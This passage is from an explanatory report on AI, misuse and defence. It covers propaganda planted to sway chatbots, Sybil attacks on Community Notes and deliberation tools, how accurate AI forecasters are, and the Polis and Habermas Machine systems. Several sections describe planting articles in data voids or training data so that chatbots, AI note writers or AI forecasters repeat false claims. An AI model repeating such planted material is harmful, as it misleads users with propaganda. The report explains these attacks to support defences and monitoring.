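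A model hasn't necessarily absorbed everything in the archive. DFRLab gave an open-weight model from Meta the opening of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. But it couldn't reproduce articles from another Russian operation, even though that operation had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Completing an article also doesn't show that the model would present it to a user as true.

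Estimates of how often chatbots repeat such claims vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in 33% of answers. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, while 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. The study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that warned users about the claim. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports newer research in which chatbots still cited such material.

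*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that chatbots cited Pravda almost only on narrow subjects that no reputable outlet had covered, and it blames these gaps more than deliberate manipulation. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who invents an event has chosen a subject with no reliable coverage. For the first few hours, the planted articles may be all that a chatbot can find. Official websites that block automated readers, a problem DiResta noted, make such gaps larger. An AI note writer could find the same planted articles, although human raters could still reject its note.

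Deliberation platforms are exposed to Sybil attacks, in which one person takes part under many identities, but the evidence here is thinner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. This shows how easily one person can create many participants when nothing limits them, but Moltbook isn't a forum for public decisions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents deliberated on behalf of human participants, and 80% of those people were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the result, though this figure doesn't show how often manipulation happens.

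### Limiting what fake participants can do

One defence is to make participants earn influence. X allows a new AI note writer ten notes a day and, as DiResta explains, raises the limit to as many as 500 if enough of its notes prove helpful. Platforms can treat raters and voters the same way. But many small votes still add up. If a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of an established member's, 1,000 fake newcomers have the weight of ten established members. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes such a system for AI agents, concedes this and calls waiting periods a weak barrier against patient attackers. AI also makes it easier for a persona to earn trust through months of useful work. Limiting newcomers' influence also gives honest ones less say, and Community Notes already has too few raters.

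Random selection makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate votes. Suppose an attacker controls 500 of a platform's 10,000 raters. If raters choose what to rate, all 500 can rate the same note. If the platform draws 20 raters at random for each note, the attacker gets one place on average and has about a 0.3% chance of getting five or more. A deliberation can draw its participants from the general population, as Taiwan has done. But some people who are chosen won't respond, which causes delay, and the draw offers little protection if most of the pool is fake. Drawing from an official register keeps out invented people, but it also excludes real people who aren't on it.

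The most direct defence is proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to one real person who has no other account. A trusted body could check someone's identity once and issue a credential that confirms the check to platforms without revealing the person's name. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but they describe serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and biometric checks such as face or iris scans create privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if anyone can connect an account to them. Letting verified users post anonymously would reduce this danger if the body issuing the credentials protects its records.

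Criminals can get around identity checks too, as the operation that stockpiled exchange accounts did. Attackers can also hijack verified accounts or rent them from their owners, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check periodically. They also suggest a small subscription fee. A dollar a month would cost most users little, but an operator with 10,000 personas would pay $10,000 a month, which would deter a small group more than a government. The fee would also shut out people who can't pay online.

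Even perfect identity checks leave some room for manipulation. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) simulated a vote in which every participant was verified, and people who contributed early could still skew which arguments everyone else saw. A platform therefore also has to vary what it shows. A verified person can also let an AI write everything they post.

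### Noticing that a tool has been captured

A captured tool can seem normal to most of its users. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, the share of the targeted side's notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's share barely changed. A maintainer could watch for such a gap, but people would need to judge which side each note favours, because the algorithm's own estimates can be badly wrong. A gap can also appear without capture, for example when one party makes more false claims during a campaign.

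An attack on good notes from every side would leave no such gap. To detect it, the maintainer would have to give independent fact-checkers a random sample of both published and rejected notes. The maintainer could also have randomly chosen people rate the same notes as the volunteers. If the two groups consistently disagreed about one politician's posts, someone might be organising the volunteers.

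Deliberation platforms can test their AI summaries with planted comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes adding reworded copies of existing comments and checking whether the AI's summary then credits different contributions. It treats a change of 10% or more among the top three as a failure. It also recommends having a random group of participants review the draft before everyone votes, and letting people appeal if a filter flags what they wrote.

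The maintainer of a chatbot or an AI note writer can ask it the same questions every week and record which websites its answers cite. If an unfamiliar site suddenly appears in many answers, the maintainer can block it from searches. Developers have to catch planted articles before training because, according to DFRLab, the only remedy afterwards is expensive retraining.

These checks need data and someone willing to examine it. The British operation showed warning signs, including repeated wording and two accounts that were active almost only during the election, yet Indicator's report on it appeared more than a year after the vote. Ratings data also don't reveal who is behind an account. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* traced the system's most active pseudonymous contributor to the company Web3 Antivirus, and X's own role in the AI-written notes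 became clear only when X published the design of its AI note writer. A platform has little reason to investigate its own influence, so at least some auditors have to come from outside the platform.

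## Forecasting threats with AI and aggregated judgment

Fact-checkers and tools that detect fakes work on material that is already published, but a forecast can come before the harm. This would matter most for attacks that leave few public traces. A checkable forecast gives a probability that a precisely worded event will happen by a set date. For example, forecasters can be scored on "Will an intruder interrupt the water supply of a British town before 1 July?", but "Will AI make attacks on waterworks worse?" is too vague to score.

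### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through research in stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes Cassi AI's system, which then led the Institute's leaderboard. The system splits the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then each estimate the probability, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final figure.

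For the waterworks question, the smaller questions might be how often intruders have reached such controls before, how many towns use equipment with a known flaw, and whether anyone has published a way to exploit that flaw. Forecasters usually start from the base rate, which is the frequency of similar past events.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in enough detail to show what each stage contributes. Ten copies of a model research the question independently, and each bases its next search on what it has already found. A supervisor model reads the ten arguments, identifies disagreements and searches for facts that would settle them. Its answer replaces the average of the ten only when its confidence in the correction is high. Finally, a formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models hedge and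 may answer 60% where the evidence supports 85%.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 498 questions, a single run of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182. Averaging ten runs improved the score to 0.1140, using the supervisor improved it to 0.1125, and the complete system scored 0.1076. The median superforecast scored 0.1110, too close to the complete system's score for the test to show which was more accurate.

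When a model read the ten forecasts and wrote its own, it scored worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. On current events, search mattered more than anything else. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is much worse than answering 50% every time.

Tests on past events need more caution because a search may return an article written after the event. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information in this way, and removing every suspicious result barely changed the score.

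### Pooling three estimates

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of the waterworks attack at 5%, 10% and 30%. The simple average is 15%. Another common method averages the log-odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

- ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94
- ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20
- ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85

The mean is −2.00, which converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.00), or about 12%. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 2% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%, so this method gives more weight to a confident low forecast than the simple average does.

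Many systems then multiply the mean by a number greater than 1, which pushes the answer towards 0% or 100%. The argument is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. Alur and colleagues used √3, about 1.73, in their correction. Multiplying by √3 here changes the mean from −2.00 to −3.46, or about 3%.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if no attack happens | Brier score if one does |
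|---|---|---|---|
| The three forecasters, scored separately and averaged | 5%, 10%, 30% | 0.034 | 0.734 |
| Simple average | 15% | 0.023 | 0.723 |
| Average log-odds | 12% | 0.014 | 0.775 |
| Average log-odds × 1.73 | 3% | 0.001 | 0.940 |

Because the score squares each error, the simple average never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. This is the main mathematical reason to pool forecasts. The other two methods score better than the simple average if the attack doesn't happen and worse if it does. A single outcome can't show which method is best, so researchers compare them over hundreds of questions.

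### Where accuracy stands

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Institute reported that several systems had probably become as accurate as the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would give the leader at least as large an advantage in about 41% of samples. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI entrant from a named team to do so. Market questions often require judgement about one-off events, so they are closer to the forecasts a defender needs.

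The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The Institute statistically adjusted for differences in question difficulty, but it says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent results on human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points.

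On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals lead by 20 points, they typically gave about 73% to an outcome the bots gave 60%. If they lead by 0.26 points, they gave it 60.2%.

The best individual forecasters still seem to be human. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, professionals took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

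Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally do better in teams that debate and revise. It also objects that some of the "market" questions are about things like whether July would be the warmest on record, which a model can answer largely from data. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a participant in an expert survey adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually win by luck.

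These are fair objections to ForecastBench, but they explain the Metaculus result less well, because the human forecasts on Metaculus are new and the professionals can see and discuss each other's predictions. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", but Wilson's more recent figures no longer show such a lead. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in human forecasters doing better, as AI companies do in AI doing better. On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now too close to tell apart.

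### What forecasters add to a market price

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. ForecastBench gives entrants this price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, which suggests it was mostly repeating them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether entrants add anything to the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 scored significantly worse than if they had submitted the market price itself. None reliably beat it after correction for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but even if the two perform equally well, neither has clearly improved on the market.

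This matters for misuse because no busy market exists on whether a particular person is planning an attack. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the market price, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it.

Good search of published information can replace part of what a market price provides. On 76 market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without seeing any prices, while the prices alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). On 1,610 harder questions from busier markets, it scored 0.126, worse than the price at 0.111, but a weighted mix of the two scored 0.106. An AI forecaster can therefore add something even where a well-informed crowd already exists.

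### The evidence problem with rare attacks

A good record of forecasting elections and share prices doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for catastrophes. Testing forecasts of catastrophes directly would take a very long time because such events are rare.

Suppose attacks of some kind really have a 1% chance of happening in each of many separate cases. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.1%. The second is underestimating the danger tenfold, which could mean the difference between paying for a defence and doing without it. After each case, we can compare the probabilities that the two gave to what happened. The natural logarithm of that ratio measures the evidence for the better forecaster, in units called nats:

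- If an attack happens, the evidence is ln(0.01 / 0.001) = 2.303.
- If no attack happens, it is ln(0.99 / 0.999) = −0.00905.
- The expected gain per question is 0.01 × 2.303 + 0.99 × (−0.00905) = 0.0141 nats.

The total has to reach ln 20, or 2.996, for the evidence to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1. At 0.0141 per question, that takes about 213 questions, or 213 years at one question a year. Forecasting 20 unrelated kinds of attack each year would shorten this to almost 11 years, but real attacks are rarely unrelated, since one new AI model can make several kinds easier at once.

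Even 213 questions may not be enough, because that figure is based on the average result. There is a 12% chance that none of the 213 cases involves an attack, and the evidence would then favour the complacent forecaster by about 7 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 against that forecaster would require at least three attacks among the 213 cases, and the chance of that is only about 36%.

The Brier score makes the problem harder to see. In this example, the complacent forecaster's expected score is only 0.000081 worse, about one-fiftieth of the AIA Forecaster's gain from averaging ten runs. A system could therefore move up a leaderboard while becoming much worse at judging rare dangers.

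The correction for hedging shows how that might happen. Multiplying log-odds by 1.73 turns a forecast of 1% into one of 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900. This may be right for ordinary questions, where models exaggerate the chance of surprises. Whether it's right for rare attacks is unknown, and a developer who tunes a system on ordinary questions would have little reason to notice if it were wrong.

By contrast, if 1% of a certain kind of payment is fraudulent, a large bank can collect 213 cases of fraud very quickly and keep correcting its forecasts. AI forecasting is therefore easiest to trust for cumulative harm, where each mistake does little enough damage that forecasters can learn from it.

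### Forecasts about misuse so far

Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by forecasting steps toward a catastrophe, such as AI gaining a particular capability by a certain date. These forecasts can be checked within a few years, and their accuracy shows whether forecasters understand the subject.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal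 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the year it did. Language models also beat expectations on several standard tests, so the forecasters probably misjudged the trend rather than having bad luck on one question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked what the probability would be if AI had reached certain abilities or governments had introduced safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers.

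| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on AI models included measures to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, and a requirement that developers keep the most advanced models' weights private. Experts thought the whole package would remove most of the added risk. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, reducing the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. A government could use such an estimate to justify screening without knowing who might attack.

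Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so a defence timed to their forecast would have been at least five years late.

The 1.5% figure is the experts' opinion about a hypothetical situation, so it doesn't show that the true risk rose to 1.5% when that situation arrived. A later survey suggests that people think differently once it does. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists answered a similar question after the language model o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' unconditional estimate. The panels and definitions differed slightly, but either the later group hadn't taken the test result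 into account or it thought that passing a written test meant less than the earlier experts had assumed.

The laboratory trial gave some support to that second view, because AI helped the novices less than the same group had predicted. Virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 40% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, while superforecasters predicted 16%. About 5% finished. Forecasters had expected AI to pass the tests later than it did, but they had also overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Moving every estimate up or down by the same amount would correct only one of these errors.

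The group also disagreed widely about the epidemic itself. The median estimate of its chance was 0.3%, but a quarter of members put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold spread. After learning the trial's result, 26 members lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The spread narrowed considerably, but members had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about the danger.

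### A kind of threat or a single plot

All these figures concern a kind of threat rather than a particular attacker. They can help a government decide whether to make DNA screening compulsory, how much vaccine capacity to pay for, or which industry should fix its computers first. Police could not act on the 1.5% figure even if it were exactly right, because it would amount to about 0.03% in any given week and would not specify a person or place.

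A system needs evidence about a specific plot to forecast it. An influence campaign may leave public evidence, such as new websites, which a forecaster can use to estimate whether the sites will gain an audience before an election. Criminals who sell stolen passwords openly may reveal which companies they will attack next. But a careful person who works alone with a downloaded model may leave nothing for the search stage to find, and then even ten copies of the forecaster will only give estimates of the base rate.

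The speed of AI forecasts is still useful when a public sign does appear. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch answered a question in five minutes for $8 and cited 212 sources. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A town could afford to run the waterworks question every morning with AI, but not with a human team. The trial question was whether respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040, so the trial shows that the tool is fast and cheap, but nobody can yet say whether its answer was right.

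### When the models are wrong together

Pooling forecasts can cancel individual errors, but not errors that every forecaster makes. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 market questions without letting them search. The squared errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.42 on events from before the models' training ended, and 0.62 on later events, which the Claude models could not have memorised. Much of the rise came from the Claude models, which gave similarly cautious answers.

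Some correlation is natural, because a surprising event catches everyone out. But it limits what a larger crowd of models can do. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them leaves this share of the original error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors leaves 10% of a single forecast's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.62, averaging ten leaves about 66%, and averaging even a million leaves 62%. Ten such models therefore reduce the variance about as much as one and a half independent ones would. These figures are only an illustration, because Li, Li and Cong measured the correlation of squared errors, and the calculation requires the correlation of the errors themselves. Systems that search in different places might also have less correlated errors.

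Metaculus's results also show that adding weak forecasters can make a group worse. The team of the ten best bots was almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. A defender who wants a second opinion should therefore look for one that is both good and different from the first, such as that of a human specialist with access to private records.

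Close agreement between forecasts can also look more reassuring than it is. For the question about respiratory infections, FutureSearch's system forecast 7%, a rival system from Preseen forecast 8.8%, and a human superforecaster forecast 5% to 10%. All three may be right, but if the two AI systems use similar models and read the same articles, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

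### Attackers can forecast too

An attacker can buy the same $8 forecast, perhaps to estimate whether a company will fix a flaw before a certain date or which of several banks will be slowest to change its security checks. AI forecasters do well on ordinary questions about institutions like these, and the relevant facts are often public. The defender, however, has to predict the intentions of an attacker who keeps them secret and can change his plan after reading the defender's forecast.

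In financial markets, a forecaster's advantage can shrink when opponents have the same tools. An AI start-up founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He did not expect to repeat this, because the easy profits were gone and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Alur and colleagues also warn that widespread AI forecasting may make prediction harder in adversarial settings. For example, a forecaster trained on last year's fraud may fail once fraudsters use a similar model to work out its predictions.

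Planted articles can mislead forecasters as well as chatbots, and a recent, relevant one could pass filters like those in Cassi's system. An attacker might spread false rumours of calm to lower the estimate for the real target, or of danger elsewhere to draw defenders away. Systems that rely on market prices are also vulnerable because someone might move the price in a small market with a few large bets. Restricting searches to trusted news sources would make planting articles harder, but forecasters would miss signs that appear first in obscure places.

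### Warnings that make themselves false

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 20% chance that extortionists will shut down a hospital's computers next month. The hospital installs the missing security updates, which cuts the chance to 5%. No attack happens that month, as would probably have been the case without the updates, and the forecaster appears to have exaggerated.

The scores reinforce this impression. With a real chance of 5%, the forecaster who said 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.070. Someone who dismissed the danger and said 5% would have a better expected score, 0.048, but only because the hospital listened to the first forecaster. If officials choose advisers by score, they will gradually replace the people whose warnings reduce the risk.

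*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists this feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need better methods. One partial remedy is a pair of conditional forecasts, such as 20% if the hospital does nothing and 5% if it installs the fixes. The hospital can see how much the fixes should lower its risk, and the forecaster isn't penalised if the warning leads the hospital to prevent the harm. But only one of the two conditions comes true, so nobody can check the other forecast directly.

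For a frequent harm, such as break-ins at hospitals, defenders could at first warn only a randomly chosen half of the hospitals. The difference in break-ins between the two halves would show how much the warnings helped. Pandemics are too rare for such a comparison, and withholding a credible warning of one would be indefensible.

If a warning about an attack on a hospital only moves the attack to a school, the hospital forecast looks wrong even though the total harm hasn't changed. To measure deterrence, a forecaster therefore has to ask about other likely targets too.

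### Whether officials act on forecasts

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that decision-makers have historically made too little use of forecasts, partly because a bare probability doesn't show an official whether any available action would change it. They add that planning based on forecasts rarely develops without coordination by senior people. Language models largely drafted the report, and human researchers revised it. These are judgements about institutions in general, and they don't measure how often a warning about misuse has changed a decision.

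Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for this reason, and the epidemic study shows what these look like in practice. Sarma and colleagues also argue that governments should plan for some unlikely attacks without waiting for agreement on the probability, as defence planners already do. The arithmetic supports this when a defence is cheap compared with the harm. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. It pays for itself if the yearly chance is above 0.01%. At 0.3%, the median in Parry and colleagues' survey, the expected saving is $1.5 billion, 30 times the cost. At 0.005%, the survey's lower quartile, it's only $25 million. An official who trusts the median can approve the measure without knowing whether the true figure is 0.2% or 0.4%, but one who agrees with the sceptics will refuse. A better AI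 forecaster can't easily settle that disagreement, because rare events provide so little evidence.

Cheap AI forecasts may get more use than expensive human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes probabilities from three AI companies beside those of experts and Metaculus users. Readers can see the AI systems' reasoning and check which events have since happened. An official could defend a costly decision more easily with such a record than with an unexplained number. However, the forecasts date from different weeks and experts answered only six of the questions, so the page is a poor way to compare human and AI forecasting.

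Astral Codex Ten doubts that better forecasts will change much policy, since governments already keep policies that hardly any expert supports. Its author gives his own reaction to a forecast as an example. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement had put money and effort into. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided the question was too unusual for them and kept his hopes. He may be right, because nobody has tested these systems on enough questions of that sort. But an official could dismiss an unwelcome warning about a new kind of attack on the same grounds.

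Agreeing on a response in advance leaves less room for this. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers, which are observable events that oblige a government to reconsider its plans. An AI passing the virology test could have been one. The experts had linked that event to a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic. A government that had agreed beforehand to review DNA screening when it happened would have begun the review in April 2025, whatever its officials thought of the forecast.

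## Deliberating and turning the result into rules

Even with a perfect forecast, somebody has to choose a response, and most responses to misuse leave some people with less money, privacy or freedom. If a government makes platforms check who their advertisers are, small businesses have to hand over identity documents and the platforms lose revenue. People who disagree about these losses can hold up a rule for years. Deliberation platforms are software through which many people exchange reasons and find proposals that most of them accept. Supporters hope this software will help settle such disputes sooner, on terms the losing side can accept.

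Careful consultation has usually been slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates agreed on a ten-variable formula that both doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years. Part of the difficulty is what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. It is hard for one process to include many people, give each an equal say and have them all think carefully. A referendum gives many people an equal say but doesn't get them all to think carefully. A mini-public, a group of citizens chosen to resemble the population, achieves both equality and careful thought, but only for a few hundred people.

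### How Polis works

Polis can handle large numbers of participants because they don't converse with each other. An organiser poses a question, and any participant can write a short statement in response, such as "Platforms should refund people who lose money to a scam advertisement." Other participants vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, so arguments can't start beneath it, but they can add a statement of their own.

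The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together, then divides the map into clusters. It then picks out the statements that distinguish each cluster and the ones that every cluster accepts.

To find the second kind, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each cluster agrees with a statement and multiplies these estimates together. The estimate for a cluster is

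(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose 80 people belong to one cluster and 20 to another, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the large cluster | Agree in the small cluster | Share of everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.94 × 0.23 = 0.21 |
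| Second statement | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.74 × 0.73 = 0.54 |

The second statement is less popular but scores much higher. As with Community Notes, a large camp can't win by numbers alone. But a small cluster can block a proposal, so an operator with enough fake participants to form a cluster would have something close to a veto.

Polis analyzes votes and largely ignores what the statements mean. Tessler and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss the reasoning behind people's views, which is often the basis for a compromise. Two people may agree with the refund statement for different reasons, one to help victims and the other to punish Facebook. Polis also produces a map and a list, which somebody still has to turn into a rule.

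### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, built by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, produces a single text. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding by talking. It works with small groups, and a round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member writes a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
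2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write a new set of drafts and selects among them in the same way. The members rank the new drafts, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

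The team trained the second model on rankings that earlier participants had given, and the first on statements they had rated highly.

Steps 3 and 4 simulate an election. Suppose a group has five members and three drafts, A, B and C. The model predicts that two members would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one member ranks B first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. The team used the Schulze method, which always picks the draft that beats every other one head to head if there is one, so B wins. Counting only first choices would have produced a tie between A and C, the drafts that divide the group most.

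A 2022 predecessor instead added up how strongly each person would approve of a draft. Tessler and colleagues note that this may reward people who exaggerate. In a ranking, someone who claims to find a draft intolerable can only put it last.

### The 2024 experiment

More than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations that the team published in 2024. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That margin is modest, and Tessler and colleagues (some of whom built the system) think the system's speed matters more. It wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. Groups were less divided after the process, and a second round with critiques raised approval further. The researchers also removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election mattered most.

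In the first round, the machine weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their support. After the critiques, it gave minority views more than their proportional weight. The extra weight might be welcome where a rule needs nearly everyone's cooperation, but an organised minority could learn to exploit it.

The experiment measured whether people liked a statement. It didn't test whether the groups reached better decisions, or whether an official could have acted on what they wrote. The groups were also small, so the claim that the system could mediate between thousands of people rests on its design, which can in principle take in any number of opinions.

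### Does aiming at agreement distort the discussion?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several criticisms of AI deliberation tools made in 2025. Volpe contends that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. On this reading, people need some agreement before they can argue properly, but they should be free to end the argument in disagreement. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what a system optimises already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. He and Oleart also object that such tools present political conflicts as technical problems.

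A machine that searches for the most acceptable wording may produce vague wording. Nearly everyone can accept "platforms should do more about fraud". Far fewer will accept "platforms must refund victims within 30 days", but only the second sentence would change what a platform does.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) found some evidence of this trade-off. It compared ten ways of turning a set of opinions into one statement, and no method scored highest on both how well the statement represented the opinions and how easily a policymaker could draft from it. The evidence is thin because the scores came from two language models that judged only ten deliberations.

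*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* suggests that each summary include at least one minority objection and a line naming the conflicts the group did not resolve. It also proposes tracing whose views shaped a phrase by having the system remove a participant's contribution, rewrite the passage and check what changes. Neither proposal comes with trial results, but the first is easy to adopt. An official who knows where people still disagree can at least predict where opposition to a rule will come from.

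HABERMOLT is designed to remove the human delay. An AI agent interviews its user once, remembers the answers and then joins deliberations without asking again, so a question could in principle get an answer within minutes. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more (an average similarity of 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649), but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The agents seem to have filled gaps in their information about users with the language model's default responses. A government that consulted them in an emergency might therefore get mostly those defaults instead of the public's opinions.

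### Taiwan's assembly

Supporters most often cite a case from Taiwan that used neither Polis nor the Habermas Machine. In the early 2020s, Taiwan had a serious problem with investment fraud. Criminals bought social media advertisements in which a famous businessman appeared to recommend shares, then drew the people who responded into private chats. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, telephone and online fraud made up 18% to 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices.

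In early 2024, the digital ministry, then under the programmer and activist Audrey Tang, sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers from the government's official short number, 111. Perry and Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, record 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of about 0.9%. The organisers selected participants to match the population by age, sex and region. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 of them met online in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups were made up of people with digital jobs.

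The participants watched two short videos and had a briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal. Each group discussed the proposals and chose two questions for a panel of experts. The participants filled in the same survey before and after.

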